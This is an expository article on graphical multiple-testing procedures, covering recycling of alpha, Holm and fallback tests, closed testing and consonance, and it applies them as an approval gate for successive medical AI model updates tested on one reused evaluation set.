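# Graphical multiple-testing procedures as an approval gate for AI model updates tested on one shared evaluation set

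## Testing a series of model updates on one dataset

A graphical multiple-testing procedure tests several hypotheses while limiting the chance of even one false positive. The statistician divides a small allowance for error among the hypotheses and draws weighted arrows between them. When a test succeeds, its share of the allowance moves along the arrows to the remaining hypotheses, a step known as recycling. Frank Bretz, Carl-Fredrik Burman and their co-authors introduced the procedure in two 2009 papers, with clinical trials in mind. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) applied it to deciding which new versions of a predictive model may replace the one in use.

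One worked example comes from intensive care. A model uses a patient's age, sex, height, weight and vital signs to estimate the risk that their blood pressure will be dangerously low half an hour later. The developer trains the original version on only 40 admissions and retrains it as more admissions arrive. Each retrained version is an update, proposed to replace the model in use. Before an update goes live, it must pass a gate, a rule that approves or refuses updates based on their test results. The study put 15 updates through the gate, all tested on the same 500 admissions.

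Those 500 admissions are the test set, a group of cases with known outcomes that were not used in training. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, recommends that test data be independent of the data used to build and tune a model, since a model can fit chance patterns in its training cases and then do worse on new patients. By the same logic, every update would ideally be tested on patients who were not used to test an earlier version. But getting the correct answer, or label, for each new case is often too expensive or too slow. A bedside monitor supplies it in the blood-pressure case, but other products have no such easy source. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, describe software that looks for blocked arteries on brain scans, which its maker evaluated using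 images read by neuroradiologists, and a blood test for early cancer whose correct answer can take 30 months to arrive. Developers who want to release an update every few weeks cannot wait for new labels like these, so they reuse the old ones. The result is a reused test set, one fixed sample of labelled cases used to test every update.

### The null hypothesis and its two comparators

The null hypothesis is that an update is unacceptable. The gate approves the update only if the test results would be unlikely if this hypothesis were true. Rejecting the null hypothesis means approving the update, and a false approval is the approval of an unacceptable update. A refusal does not prove that the update is unacceptable, because the test set may be too small to show that a good update is good.

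"Unacceptable" needs a measure of error and a model to compare with. For the error, take a loss function $\ell$, which assigns a number to each prediction according to how wrong it was. One choice is the squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, where 1 stands for an event and 0 for none. A predicted risk of 0.8 then costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The expected loss, written $\mathbb{E}$, is the average over the whole population of patients the model is meant for, of whom the 500 in the test set are a sample. Let $X$ be a patient's data, $Y$ the outcome, $f_0$ the original model and $f_j$ the $j$-th update. The null hypothesis "no better than the original model" is then

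$$H_j:\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f_j(X),Y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f_0(X),Y)].$$

A stricter developer can compare each update with the model that the gate approved most recently. Writing that model as $f_{a(j)}$, the null hypothesis "no better than the last approved model" is

$$H_j:\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f_j(X),Y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f_{a(j)}(X),Y)].$$

Suppose the original model has an expected loss of 0.20, the gate approves a first update with 0.16, and the developer then proposes a second with 0.18. If the gate compares each update with the original model, the second update is acceptable, even though releasing it would make the model in use worse. Comparing each update with the last approved model avoids this problem, so every correct approval improves performance. However, the null hypothesis for the second update then cannot be specified until the first result is known, because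 it compares the second update with the first if the gate approved that one, and with the original model if it did not.

Either comparator can work badly when the gate tolerates small losses, as regulators often do for changes that bring some other benefit. In their 2019 simulations, Feng and colleagues judged a classifier on sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and specificity (the share of unaffected people it clears). An update was acceptable if it was at most 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one. The simulated developer kept proposing models that were 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Two approvals therefore lowered both measures by 0.0125, although each update met the gate's criteria. When the comparator was the last approved model, sensitivity and specificity both ended well below where they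 started, a gradual decline that drug researchers call bio-creep.

Comparing each proposal with the original model worked badly in a different simulation, in which the proposals' performance improved for fifteen rounds and then fell and rose every ten. The gate behaved much as if it approved everything, so the performance of the model in use rose and fell with that of the proposals. Each test used newly collected patients, so data reuse did not cause the problem. With no tolerance, as in the two formulas above, creep cannot occur if every approval against the last approved model is correct.

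### Testing one update

Many risk models are evaluated by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, instead of the average loss. If an alarm sounds whenever the predicted risk exceeds a cut-off, the ROC curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of events that the alarm catches against the share of patients without the event for whom it sounds. The AUC equals the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the event than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If 50 of the 500 patients in a test set have the event, there are 22,500 pairs of one patient with the event and one without, and the estimated AUC is the share of these pairs that the model ranks correctly. The formulas above still apply because 1 minus AUC is also an expected loss,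 namely the probability of ranking such a pair wrongly, if ties are ignored.

In the blood-pressure study, the null hypothesis was that an update was unacceptable, meaning that its AUC did not exceed the original model's by a required margin or that its average predicted risk differed from the actual event rate by more than 0.05. The required margin rose by 0.01 after each approval, which pushed the developer to keep improving the model while every update was still compared with the original.

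The null hypothesis concerns all patients, and the hospital has 500. Suppose that on those 500 an update's AUC is 0.03 higher than the original model's, and that a difference of this kind typically varies by about 0.02 from one sample of 500 to the next (its standard error). The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if the two models were in truth equally good. Using the normal approximation, it is 6.7%. A valid p-value has one property on which everything later depends: if the null hypothesis is true, then

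$$P(p \le x) \le x \quad\text{for every } x \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The gate approves the update if the p-value is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the update in the example passes, and a useless update would pass at most one time in ten.

The gate also has to approve good updates. Its power is the probability that it approves an update that is truly better by a stated amount. If the true AUC gain is 0.03 and the standard error is again 0.02, even a single test on 500 patients with a 10% threshold has a power of about 59%, so it misses an improvement of this size about two times in five.

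### Why a 10% test for each update is not enough

Suppose the developer submits ten updates that are all exactly as good as the original model, and the gate tests each at the 10% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of refusing all ten would be $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one false approval would be about 65%. With fifteen updates, it would be about 79%.

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false approval in the whole series, and alpha is the upper limit that the developer or regulator sets on it. Other error rates are defined differently, for instance as the proportion of all approvals that are false. Feng and colleagues set alpha at 10% in their 2022 simulations and required strong control, which means the limit must hold no matter which null hypotheses are true.

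Strong control limits the chance of a false approval even when some updates work. Consider a gate that tests the first update at the 10% level and, if it passes, approves all later updates without testing them. If every update is useless, the chance of any false approval is 10%, as required. But if the first update is excellent, the gate will almost certainly approve it and then every later update, however harmful. Such a gate limits errors only when no update works, and a developer who expected that would have no reason to build a gate.

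The 65% figure assumed independent comparisons, but these are dependent because they all use the same 500 patients and, with the original model as comparator, the same list of that model's errors on them. If the original model happened to do worse on these patients than it would on the population, all ten updates will look good together. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, describe the same dependence in platform trials, where several treatments share a control group. Successive model updates are also related because they train on largely the same data and make similar predictions. The true family-wise error rate of ten useless updates tested at 10% each can therefore be as low as 10%, if all ten are copies of one model, or in principle as high as 100%, if no two false approvals ever coincide.

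The 2022 study simulated an uncorrected gate that tested 50 updates on the same 100 cases, with a separate 10% threshold for each update. The original model was already the best possible, so all the updates were unacceptable. The simulated developer altered one irrelevant coefficient at a time and pushed further in any direction that had led to an approval. The gate made at least one false approval in 75% of runs, which is too often for it to be useful. By the last round, the tests indicated an AUC gain of at least 0.02, while the true AUC had dropped by 0.025 on average. Fifty independent tests with a 10% error rate each would have produced at least one false approval more than 99% of the time. The lower rate in the simulation is to be expected, given that the tests shared their cases and the updates were worse than the original model rather than level with it.

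### The union bound and the Bonferroni correction

What the gate needs is a limit that holds for any pattern of dependence. The union bound provides one. For any events $A_1,\dots,A_m$,

$$P(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_m) \;\le\; P(A_1)+P(A_2)+\dots+P(A_m).$$

The inequality holds because the right-hand side counts each outcome once for every event that contains it, so it counts every outcome on the left at least once.

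To turn this into a gate for $m$ updates, give update $j$ its own threshold $\alpha_j$ and choose the thresholds so that they add up to no more than alpha. Let $T$ be the set of updates whose null hypotheses are true. A false approval occurs when some update in $T$ has a p-value at or below its threshold, and so

$$\text{FWER} = P\big(p_j \le \alpha_j \text{ for some } j \in T\big) \;\le\; \sum_{j\in T} P(p_j \le \alpha_j) \;\le\; \sum_{j\in T}\alpha_j \;\le\; \alpha.$$

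From left to right, the steps use the union bound, the defining property of a p-value, and the fact that $T$ is at most the whole list. The argument holds whichever updates belong to $T$, so the control is strong. This is the Bonferroni correction. In its usual form, every update gets the same threshold, $\alpha/m$, which is 1% for ten updates and an alpha of 10%. The shares may be unequal. One example in the FDA's guidance for drug makers, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), splits alpha in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which would give thresholds of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% for an alpha of 10%.

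The correction is safe, but it reduces power. For the update with a true AUC gain of 0.03, the chance of approval falls from 59% at a threshold of 10% to about 20% at a threshold of 1%. To restore the lost power, the hospital would need roughly 1,400 patients instead of 500, and it reused the test set to avoid collecting more. If the developer cannot say how many updates there will be, the thresholds must shrink towards zero to keep their sum below alpha. Robertson and colleagues note that this also reduces the chance of approving a late update.

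Some of this strictness is unnecessary. For ten independent useless updates, thresholds of 1% give a family-wise error rate of 9.6%, close to the 10% limit. For ten near-copies of one model, false approvals occur all together or not at all, so the rate is hardly more than 1% and the gate is about ten times stricter than it needs to be. The bound is also loose when some updates are real improvements, because the sum in the last step of the proof includes only updates whose null hypotheses are true. The alpha set aside for the real improvements guards against errors that cannot happen, and recycling makes that alpha available for testing other updates.

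### A list fixed in advance

Drug trials faced this problem long before AI model developers did. A single trial may compare several doses with a placebo and measure several outcomes, or endpoints, for each dose. Spiers, Grayling and colleagues (2026), in *Gain-function optimisation of graphical multiple testing procedures for confirmatory clinical trials*, give the example of an osteoporosis drug that might reduce spinal fractures, reduce hip fractures and raise bone density, where each proven effect can add a claim to the label. Each added claim also raises the chance that at least one is false. The FDA calculates that if a trial tests ten independent endpoints, each with a 2.5% risk of a false favourable finding, the chance of at least one such finding is about 22%. Regulators therefore expect strong control of the family-wise error rate when a label will include several claims, so trial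 statisticians have had good reason to look for methods that lose less power than an equal Bonferroni split.

Those methods begin with a complete list of hypotheses. The FDA asks sponsors to specify all endpoints, doses and analyses beforehand and not to change the analysis plan once they know which patients received the drug. A model developer rarely has a comparable list, because it may build a fourth update only after the third fails or a new hospital begins to share its records. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) goes partway towards such a list by letting the maker of an AI medical device describe future changes once and then make them without a new application for each. The FDA wants the plan to contain a limited number of specific modifications with acceptance criteria set in advance, and a significant change outside the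 plan will probably need a new submission. But the plan may include retraining on new data, and the gate will then have to test hypotheses about retrained models that do not exist when the maker writes the plan.

The Bonferroni proof relies on $P(p_j \le \alpha_j) \le \alpha_j$ for each unacceptable update. This inequality holds when the developer chooses the update without knowing anything about the test patients. But the developer learns something about those patients from each approval or refusal. If the next update uses that information, it is no longer independent of the test set, and a useless model may pass more often than its threshold allows. Can a gate's guarantee on false approvals still hold when every update may depend on earlier decisions, and how many good updates must the gate reject to maintain it?

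## How the graphical procedure works and why it controls the error rate

In *A graphical approach to sequentially rejective multiple test procedures* (2009), Bretz, Maurer, Brannath and Posch proved that the procedure controls the error rate when the list of hypotheses is complete before anyone sees the data and all the p-values are available together. This is an easier case than the model developer's. A developer would meet both conditions by building every update before testing them all at once.

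### Moving alpha through a graph

The graph has one node for each update. Node $j$ has a node weight $w_j$, the fraction of alpha that the null hypothesis $H_j$ holds at the start, so the first threshold for update $j$ is $\alpha_j = w_j\alpha$. An edge is an arrow from one node to another. The edge from $j$ to $k$ has an edge weight $g_{jk}$, the fraction of $\alpha_j$ that moves to $H_k$ if the gate approves update $j$. The table of all the edge weights is the transition matrix. The statistician may choose any numbers that satisfy

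$$w_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_{j} w_j \le 1,\qquad 0\le g_{jk}\le 1,\quad g_{jj}=0,\quad \sum_{k} g_{jk}\le 1 \ \text{ for every } j.$$

The condition on the node weights is the Bonferroni condition, which keeps the sum of the thresholds at or below alpha. The conditions on the edge weights prevent a node from passing on more alpha than it holds or passing any to itself.

Once the p-values are in, the gate works through four steps:

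1. Find an update whose p-value is at or below its current threshold. If there is none, refuse all the remaining updates and stop.
2. Approve that update, $j$, and raise the threshold of every remaining update $\ell$ from $\alpha_\ell$ to $\alpha_\ell+\alpha_j g_{j\ell}$.
3. Recalculate the edge weight from each remaining node $\ell$ to each other remaining node $k$, using the old values on the right-hand side:

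$$g_{\ell k}\;\leftarrow\;\frac{g_{\ell k}+g_{\ell j}\,g_{jk}}{1-g_{\ell j}\,g_{j\ell}}.$$

4. Remove node $j$ and return to step 1.

Each round removes one node, so there are at most $m$ rounds for $m$ updates. The total alpha in the graph never increases, but it can decrease if the edges leaving an approved update carry less than all of that update's alpha. An update that keeps failing its test retains its alpha, which the other updates cannot use.

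### The edge formula

Step 3 is needed because edges that led to node $j$ now lead nowhere. If the gate later approves update $\ell$, a fraction $g_{\ell k}$ of the alpha leaving node $\ell$ goes straight to $k$, which is the first term in the numerator. Another fraction, $g_{\ell j}$, would have gone to $j$. It now continues along the edges that used to leave $j$, so $g_{\ell j}g_{jk}$ of the original amount arrives at $k$, which is the second term.

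The denominator deals with loops. If edges run in both directions between $\ell$ and $j$, a fraction $x=g_{\ell j}g_{j\ell}$ goes from $\ell$ to $j$ and straight back to $\ell$. But update $\ell$ will have left the graph by then, so the returning alpha has to go out again along the same edges. A fraction $x$ of it comes back once more, and so on. The total that reaches $k$ is therefore the numerator multiplied by

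$$1+x+x^2+x^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-x}.$$

If $x=1$, all the alpha of $\ell$ goes to $j$ and all the alpha of $j$ goes to $\ell$, so none of it can reach $k$. The formula would give $0/0$, so the procedure sets the new edge weight to zero.

*gMCP* (Rohmeyer, 2024), the manual of a software package for these procedures, includes an example with six hypotheses in which both effects occur. Among five of the nodes, labelled A to E here, B has edges of weight 1/3 to A, C and D, and A has edges of weight 1/2 to B and E. When the procedure rejects A, the loop between A and B has $x = 1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/6$, so the denominator is 5/6. The edges from B to C and from B to D rise from 1/3 to 0.4, and a new edge from B to E appears with a weight of 0.2, replacing the path through A. The three weights again add up to 1. In general, the weights leaving a node add up to at most 1 after this step, because the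 numerators add up to at most $(1-g_{\ell j})+g_{\ell j}(1-g_{j\ell})$, which equals the denominator.

### Three updates, alpha of 5%

The 2009 paper illustrates the algorithm with three hypotheses, an alpha of 0.05, and p-values of 0.02, 0.055 and 0.012. Each node weight is 1/3 and each of the six edge weights is 1/2.

| Round | Update 1 (p = 0.02) | Update 2 (p = 0.055) | Update 3 (p = 0.012) | Decision |
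|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | approve update 3 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.025 | – | approve update 1 |
| 3 | – | 0.05 | – | refuse update 2 and stop |

In the first round, only update 3 passes. Half of its 0.0167 alpha goes to each of the other two updates, which raises their thresholds to 0.025. The edge from update 1 to update 2 becomes $(1/2+1/4)/(1-1/4)=1$, so when update 1 passes in the second round, all of its alpha moves to update 2. Update 2 is then tested at the full 0.05 and narrowly fails.

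A Bonferroni correction without recycling would have approved only update 3. With these p-values, the graphical procedure approves the same updates as an uncorrected 5% test of each one, while limiting the family-wise error rate to 5%.

### Older tests as special cases

The graph in this example reproduces a test that Sture Holm published in 1979. For $m$ updates, Holm's test has node weights of $1/m$ and edge weights of $1/(m-1)$, and after $r$ approvals every remaining update has a threshold of $\alpha/(m-r)$. If the earlier update with a true AUC gain of 0.03 is one of ten tested with an alpha of 10%, it starts with a threshold of 1% and a 20% chance of approval, the same as under a Bonferroni correction. After five other updates are approved, its threshold rises to 2% and its chance to 29%. After eight, its threshold is 5% and its chance is 44%.

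Recycling does not make the first approval more likely, however, because alpha moves only after an update passes at its initial threshold. The probability of approving at least one update is therefore the same as under a Bonferroni correction with the same node weights.

A fixed-sequence test puts all of alpha on the first hypothesis and has an edge of weight 1 from each hypothesis to the next. It tests each update at the full alpha until one fails, then stops. This works well if the good updates come early. In the example above, testing in the order 1, 2, 3 approves update 1, stops at update 2 and never reaches update 3, which has the smallest p-value. The order 3, 1, 2 would have approved updates 3 and 1. Spiers and colleagues point out that drug companies therefore have a reason to order their hypotheses by the chance of success, even when a less certain claim would be worth more.

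The fallback test, which Brian Wiens proposed in 2003, has the same chain of edges but gives every hypothesis some alpha of its own. Testing can therefore continue after a failure, although later updates lose the alpha that the failed one would have passed on. In the original version of the test, the last hypothesis has no outgoing edge, so its alpha is wasted if it passes. *Graphical Multiple Comparison Procedures*, Xi and Brockmann's manual for another software package, lists two improved versions. The one by Wiens and Alex Dmitrienko adds edges from the last hypothesis back to the earlier ones. This table applies each test to the example's p-values, with the updates in the order 1, 2, 3.

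| Test | Node weights | Edge weights | Approved updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 1/3 each | none | 3 |
| Holm | 1/3 each | 1/2 to each other update | 1 and 3 |
| Fixed sequence | 1, 0, 0 | 1 to the next update | 1 |
| Fallback | 1/3 each | 1 to the next update | 3 |
| Improved fallback | 1/3 each | 1 to the next update, 1/2 from update 3 back to each earlier one | 1 and 3 |

The improved fallback test approves update 1 only after update 3 has passed, so it has to return to an update that failed earlier. This is a problem if updates arrive one at a time and each needs an immediate decision.

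Gatekeeping tests are for hypotheses of unequal importance. *Graphical approaches for multiple comparison procedures* (Bretz, Posch and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a trial that compares two doses of a drug with a control on a primary and a secondary endpoint. Each primary hypothesis starts with half of an alpha of 0.025, and the secondary hypotheses start with none. If a dose succeeds on its primary endpoint, its alpha moves to its own secondary endpoint, and if it succeeds there too, the alpha moves to the other dose's primary endpoint. With primary p-values of 0.01 and 0.005, both doses succeed at the threshold of 0.0125. Each secondary hypothesis is then tested at 0.0125, and with p-values of 0.1 and 0.5, both doses fail on the secondary endpoint. A model developer could use this graph for two new base models and one refinement of each, since a refinement has no use unless the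 gate approves the model it refines.

Some gatekeeping graphs contain edges with a tiny weight $\varepsilon$, which have no effect until the hypotheses on the other edges have been rejected. In Rohmeyer's example, each of two primary hypotheses starts with half of alpha and, if rejected, passes half of its share to each of two secondary hypotheses. Each secondary hypothesis passes a fraction $\varepsilon$ to a different primary hypothesis and the rest to the other secondary one. In one possible case, alpha is 5% and the p-values are 0.02 and 0.04 for the primary hypotheses and 0.01 and 0.02 for the secondary ones. The first primary hypothesis is rejected at a threshold of 0.025, then the secondary ones at 0.0125 and 0.025. By then the edge from the last secondary hypothesis to the second primary one has grown from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/\varepsilon = 1$, because the denominator in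 the edge formula has also shrunk to $\varepsilon$. The second primary hypothesis therefore receives the full 5% and is rejected too. Without the tiny edges, its threshold would have stayed at 0.025 and it would not have been rejected.

Carl-Fredrik Burman, Christian Sonesson and Olivier Guilbaud independently arrived at much the same idea in *A recycling framework for the construction of Bonferroni-based multiple tests* (2009). They describe alpha as "test mass", which the statistician splits among the hypotheses and recycles after each rejection. The term "recycling" comes from their work. Their diagrams and rejection algorithm differ from those of Bretz and his co-authors, but both papers build on closed testing.

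### Closed testing

Ruth Marcus, Eric Peritz and K. Ruben Gabriel published the closed testing principle in 1976. It uses joint hypotheses, each stating that every update in some group is unacceptable. For a group $J$, the joint hypothesis is

$$H_J=\bigcap_{j\in J}H_j.$$

Three updates give seven joint hypotheses: $H_1$, $H_2$, $H_3$, $H_1\cap H_2$, $H_1\cap H_3$, $H_2\cap H_3$ and $H_1\cap H_2\cap H_3$. For each joint hypothesis, the statistician chooses a test that rejects it with probability at most alpha if it is true. The gate may approve update $i$ only if the tests reject every joint hypothesis that contains $H_i$. To approve update 1, for example, the tests must reject $H_1$, $H_1\cap H_2$, $H_1\cap H_3$ and $H_1\cap H_2\cap H_3$.

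To see why this rule limits the family-wise error rate, let $T$ be the set of updates that really are unacceptable. The joint hypothesis $H_T$ is then true, so its test rejects it with probability at most alpha. A false approval is the approval of an update in $T$, which the rule permits only if the test has rejected $H_T$. The probability of one or more false approvals is therefore at most alpha. Nobody has to know which updates are in $T$, because the rule covers every group that $T$ could be.

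The tests of the joint hypotheses can be weighted Bonferroni tests. Give each update $j$ in the group $J$ a weight $w_j(J)$, with the weights in each group adding up to no more than 1, and reject $H_J$ if

$$p_j\le w_j(J)\,\alpha\quad\text{for at least one } j \text{ in } J.$$

If all the updates in $J$ are unacceptable, this happens with probability at most alpha, by the union bound. The weights $w_j(J)$ are the node weights left in the graph after removing every node outside $J$ as if the gate had approved it, whatever its p-value. For the Holm graph, each update in a group of two has a weight of 1/2, and a single update has a weight of 1. Hommel (1988) had already noted that Bonferroni tests of the joint hypotheses lead to Holm's procedure. For the p-values 0.02, 0.055 and 0.012, these tests give the following results.

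| Joint hypothesis | Threshold for each member | Members that pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H_1\cap H_2\cap H_3$ | 0.0167 | 3 | rejected |
| $H_1\cap H_2$ | 0.025 | 1 | rejected |
| $H_1\cap H_3$ | 0.025 | 1 and 3 | rejected |
| $H_2\cap H_3$ | 0.025 | 3 | rejected |
| $H_1$ | 0.05 | 1 | rejected |
| $H_2$ | 0.05 | none | not rejected |
| $H_3$ | 0.05 | 3 | rejected |

All four joint hypotheses containing $H_1$ and all four containing $H_3$ are rejected, so updates 1 and 3 pass. Update 2 fails because $H_2$ on its own is not rejected. The graphical procedure gave the same decisions in three rounds.

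Seven tests are manageable, but $m$ updates have $2^m-1$ joint hypotheses, which is 1,023 for ten updates and 32,767 for the fifteen updates in the blood-pressure study. The number of weights grows even faster and reaches 5,120 for ten updates. The statistician does not have to choose these one by one, because the graph for ten updates has only 10 node weights and 90 edge weights, which determine all the others.

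### Consonance and the shortcut

The graph also saves the work of carrying out the joint tests. This depends on a property that not all tests have, which is that whenever a joint hypothesis is rejected, at least one of the updates it covers can be approved. Fisher's method, which multiplies p-values together, lacks this property. Suppose two updates each have a p-value of 0.06, from independent tests, and alpha is 5%. Fisher's method gives a joint p-value of about 0.024. Closed testing would therefore reject the hypothesis that both updates are unacceptable, which is good evidence that at least one of them works, but it could approve neither because each one's own p-value is above 5%.

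A closed test is consonant if this never happens, so that whenever it rejects a joint hypothesis it can also reject at least one of the individual hypotheses in it. *On weighted parametric tests* (2016) traces the concept to Gabriel in 1969. Hommel, Bretz and Maurer (2007), in *Powerful short-cuts for multiple testing procedures with special reference to gatekeeping strategies*, developed consonant procedures from weighted hypotheses. With weighted Bonferroni tests, consonance follows from the monotonicity condition

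$$w_j(J)\le w_j(J')\quad\text{whenever } J'\subseteq J \text{ and } j\in J'.$$

In words, the weight of an update never falls when other updates leave its group.

This allows a shortcut. Let $I$ be the set of all updates, and suppose that update $j$ passes at its initial threshold, so that $p_j\le w_j(I)\alpha$. Update $j$ has at least as much weight in any smaller group $J$ that contains it, so $p_j\le w_j(J)\alpha$ and the test of $H_J$ also rejects. This one comparison is therefore enough to reject every joint hypothesis that contains $H_j$, about half of the total, and the gate can approve update $j$. A closed test of the other $m-1$ updates remains, and the gate repeats the argument with their new weights. If no remaining update passes, the test does not reject the joint hypothesis for the whole remaining set. That hypothesis contains every remaining update, so the gate can approve none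 of them and stops. The shortcut makes the same decisions as the full closed test in at most $m$ steps. For a fixed list this saves computing time, but a gate needs the shortcut once most of the joint hypotheses involve updates that the developer never builds.

The graph satisfies the condition because approving an update can only add to the thresholds of the others. But this argument assumes that $w_j(J)$ has a single value, however the nodes outside $J$ are removed. Suppose that nodes $a$ and $b$ both leave. Applying steps 2 and 3 of the algorithm first to $a$ and then to $b$ gives update $\ell$ the threshold

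$$\alpha_\ell+\frac{\alpha_a\,(g_{a\ell}+g_{ab}\,g_{b\ell})+\alpha_b\,(g_{b\ell}+g_{ba}\,g_{a\ell})}{1-g_{ab}\,g_{ba}}.$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves this expression unchanged, so removing them in the opposite order gives the same threshold. (If $g_{ab}g_{ba}=1$, none of their alpha can reach $\ell$ in either order.) The 2009 paper proves that the order of removal never affects the resulting thresholds or edge weights, for any number of nodes. If several updates pass in the same round, the gate can therefore approve them in any order and end with the same set of approvals.

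*The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari, 2010) shows that when a designer writes threshold rules by hand, without a graph, it is not enough to make the weaker check that no threshold ever falls while the gate is running. Suppose a gate tests four updates with an alpha of 10%, where updates 1 and 2 are good and updates 3 and 4 are unacceptable. The gate starts by testing updates 1 and 2 at 1% each and leaves the rest of alpha unused. If only update 1 passes, the gate tests update 3 at 9%. If only update 2 passes, it tests update 4 at 9%. If both pass, it tests updates 3 and 4 at 5% each. The thresholds in use never add up to more than 10%, and none ever falls.

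Yet the family-wise error rate can reach 18%. This happens if update 3 gets a p-value of 9% or less only in samples where update 1 passes and update 2 fails, and update 4 does so only in samples where update 2 passes and update 1 fails. The two false approvals then never occur in the same sample, so their probabilities add. The gate violates monotonicity because update 3 has a threshold of 9% when updates 2, 3 and 4 remain but only 5% when updates 3 and 4 remain. No single run of the gate reaches both situations, so watching the thresholds during a run would not reveal the fault. In a graphical procedure, approving update 2 could never lower update 3's threshold.

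### A direct proof, and what it requires in advance

Le, Yi and He (2026), in *graphMTP*, give a shorter proof of error control that avoids the joint tests. Consider the gate just before its first false approval. All its approvals so far have been correct, so every unacceptable update is still in the graph, and the remaining set $J$ contains all of $T$. By monotonicity, the current threshold of each unacceptable update $i$ is at most $w_i(T)\alpha$. A false approval can therefore occur only if some $i$ in $T$ has $p_i\le w_i(T)\alpha$, and

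$$\text{FWER}\;\le\;\sum_{i\in T}P\big(p_i\le w_i(T)\,\alpha\big)\;\le\;\alpha\sum_{i\in T}w_i(T)\;\le\;\alpha.$$

This is the Bonferroni proof with different thresholds. The alpha first assigned to the good updates is now used to test the unacceptable ones, but the proof still holds because the thresholds $w_i(T)\alpha$ add up to at most alpha. The proof makes no assumption about how the p-values depend on one another, so all the updates can be tested on the same 500 patients.

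It does require that each p-value be valid and that the thresholds $w_i(T)\alpha$ not depend on the test results. Alpha, the list of hypotheses, the node weights and the edge weights must therefore be fixed before anyone sees the data. If a trial will test a hypothesis several times as patients accumulate, Le and colleagues also require a schedule of those analyses and a rule for dividing alpha among them.

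Suppose instead that a developer sorts the updates by p-value, from smallest to largest, and then announces a fixed-sequence test in that order. The gate tests each update at the full alpha until one fails, so it approves every update with a p-value at or below alpha. Although the graph looks legitimate, this is the same as uncorrected testing, and with ten independent useless updates and an alpha of 10%, the family-wise error rate is again about 65%. When several updates pass, however, the choice of which to approve first may depend on the p-values, because it does not affect the final decisions.

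This generality makes the union bound somewhat less powerful. If the statistician knows how the test statistics are correlated, the joint tests can use higher thresholds, but these may break monotonicity. In the two-dose example with an alpha of 2.5%, Bretz and colleagues calculate a threshold of 1.35% for a primary hypothesis when all four hypotheses remain. When the other primary hypothesis leaves the group, the threshold falls to 1.25%. Without monotonicity, the shortcut no longer applies, and the statistician has to test the joint hypotheses one by one or adjust the graph.

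### Choosing the weights

Error control holds for every graph that satisfies the constraints, so the choice among graphs affects only power. The simplest approach is to give more alpha to the hypotheses that matter most, then pass it to those that matter only if the first ones are rejected. Some statisticians have used computers to search for the graph that maximises a chosen measure of power, such as the probability of rejecting at least one hypothesis, the probability of rejecting all of them, or a weighted average of the probabilities of rejecting each one.

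In September 2026, Spiers and colleagues proposed choosing the graph by a gain function, which assigns a value to every possible set of rejections. The value is typically zero unless the trial meets the minimum for regulatory approval, and each further claim adds to it. A panel of clinical, commercial and regulatory staff sets the values by rating each extra claim from 0 to 100. In their osteoporosis example, the primary result alone is worth 0.667 of the maximum, a proven reduction in hip fractures adds 0.222 and an increase in bone density adds 0.111. An optimisation program then simulates at least a million sets of p-values under assumed effects and searches for the node and edge weights with the highest average gain.

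The improvement varied by trial. For a trial with three endpoints in the whole population and the same three in a subgroup, the best graph achieved 0.814 of the maximum gain, compared with 0.778 for a fixed sequence and 0.770 for Holm's test. For a trial in atopic dermatitis, the best graph scored 0.774 and a sequence ending in Holm's test scored 0.770. In a third trial, the aim was an 85% chance of success on both endpoints for at least one of two doses. The best graph needed 1,080 patients and Holm's test needed 1,086, but the best fixed sequence needed 1,200. Holm's test, used alone or at the end of a sequence, therefore came close to the best graph in two of these three trials without any optimisation.

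These figures depend on the effects the statisticians assumed. In another example, a fixed sequence was the best graph when they treated the effects as known, with a gain of 0.803 against 0.796 for a graph that spread alpha more widely. When they allowed for uncertainty about the secondary effects, the wider graph did better, with a gain of 0.759 against 0.742 for the fixed sequence. The same reasoning supports spreading alpha across several updates when a model developer has little idea which will work.

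## Approving updates that are fixed in advance

A developer can meet the conditions of the proof without building every update first. Suppose the supplier of the blood-pressure model writes a release plan with three updates. The first retrains the model on another year of admissions, the second adds blood test results to its inputs, and the third retrains it on records from a second hospital. The plan also sets alpha, the order of the tests, the node weights and the edge weights. The supplier then builds each update from training data alone, so results on the 500 test admissions cannot affect the updates. If the gate compares every update with the original model, the null hypotheses are fixed as well, and each p-value is valid even though the plan was written before the updates were built.

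### Testing the updates in order

A trial statistician has all the p-values together and can start with whichever hypothesis passes. The gate has to decide on the first update before the second exists, so the threshold for each update can depend only on earlier results. If refusals are final, any alpha that flows back to an earlier update goes to waste, and every useful edge runs from an earlier update to a later one. Let $R_j$ be 1 if the gate approved update $j$ and 0 if it refused. The threshold for update $k$ is then

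$$\alpha_k = w_k\,\alpha+\sum_{j<k} g_{jk}\,\alpha_j\,R_j.$$

The gate no longer needs the formula for recalculating edges, because by the time it approves an update, it has already decided on every update with an edge leading to that one. Since edges only run from earlier updates to later ones, a later approval cannot raise an earlier threshold. The gate therefore makes the same decisions as the full graphical procedure would on the same graph with all the p-values available. The proof of error control still applies, whatever the dependence between the p-values.

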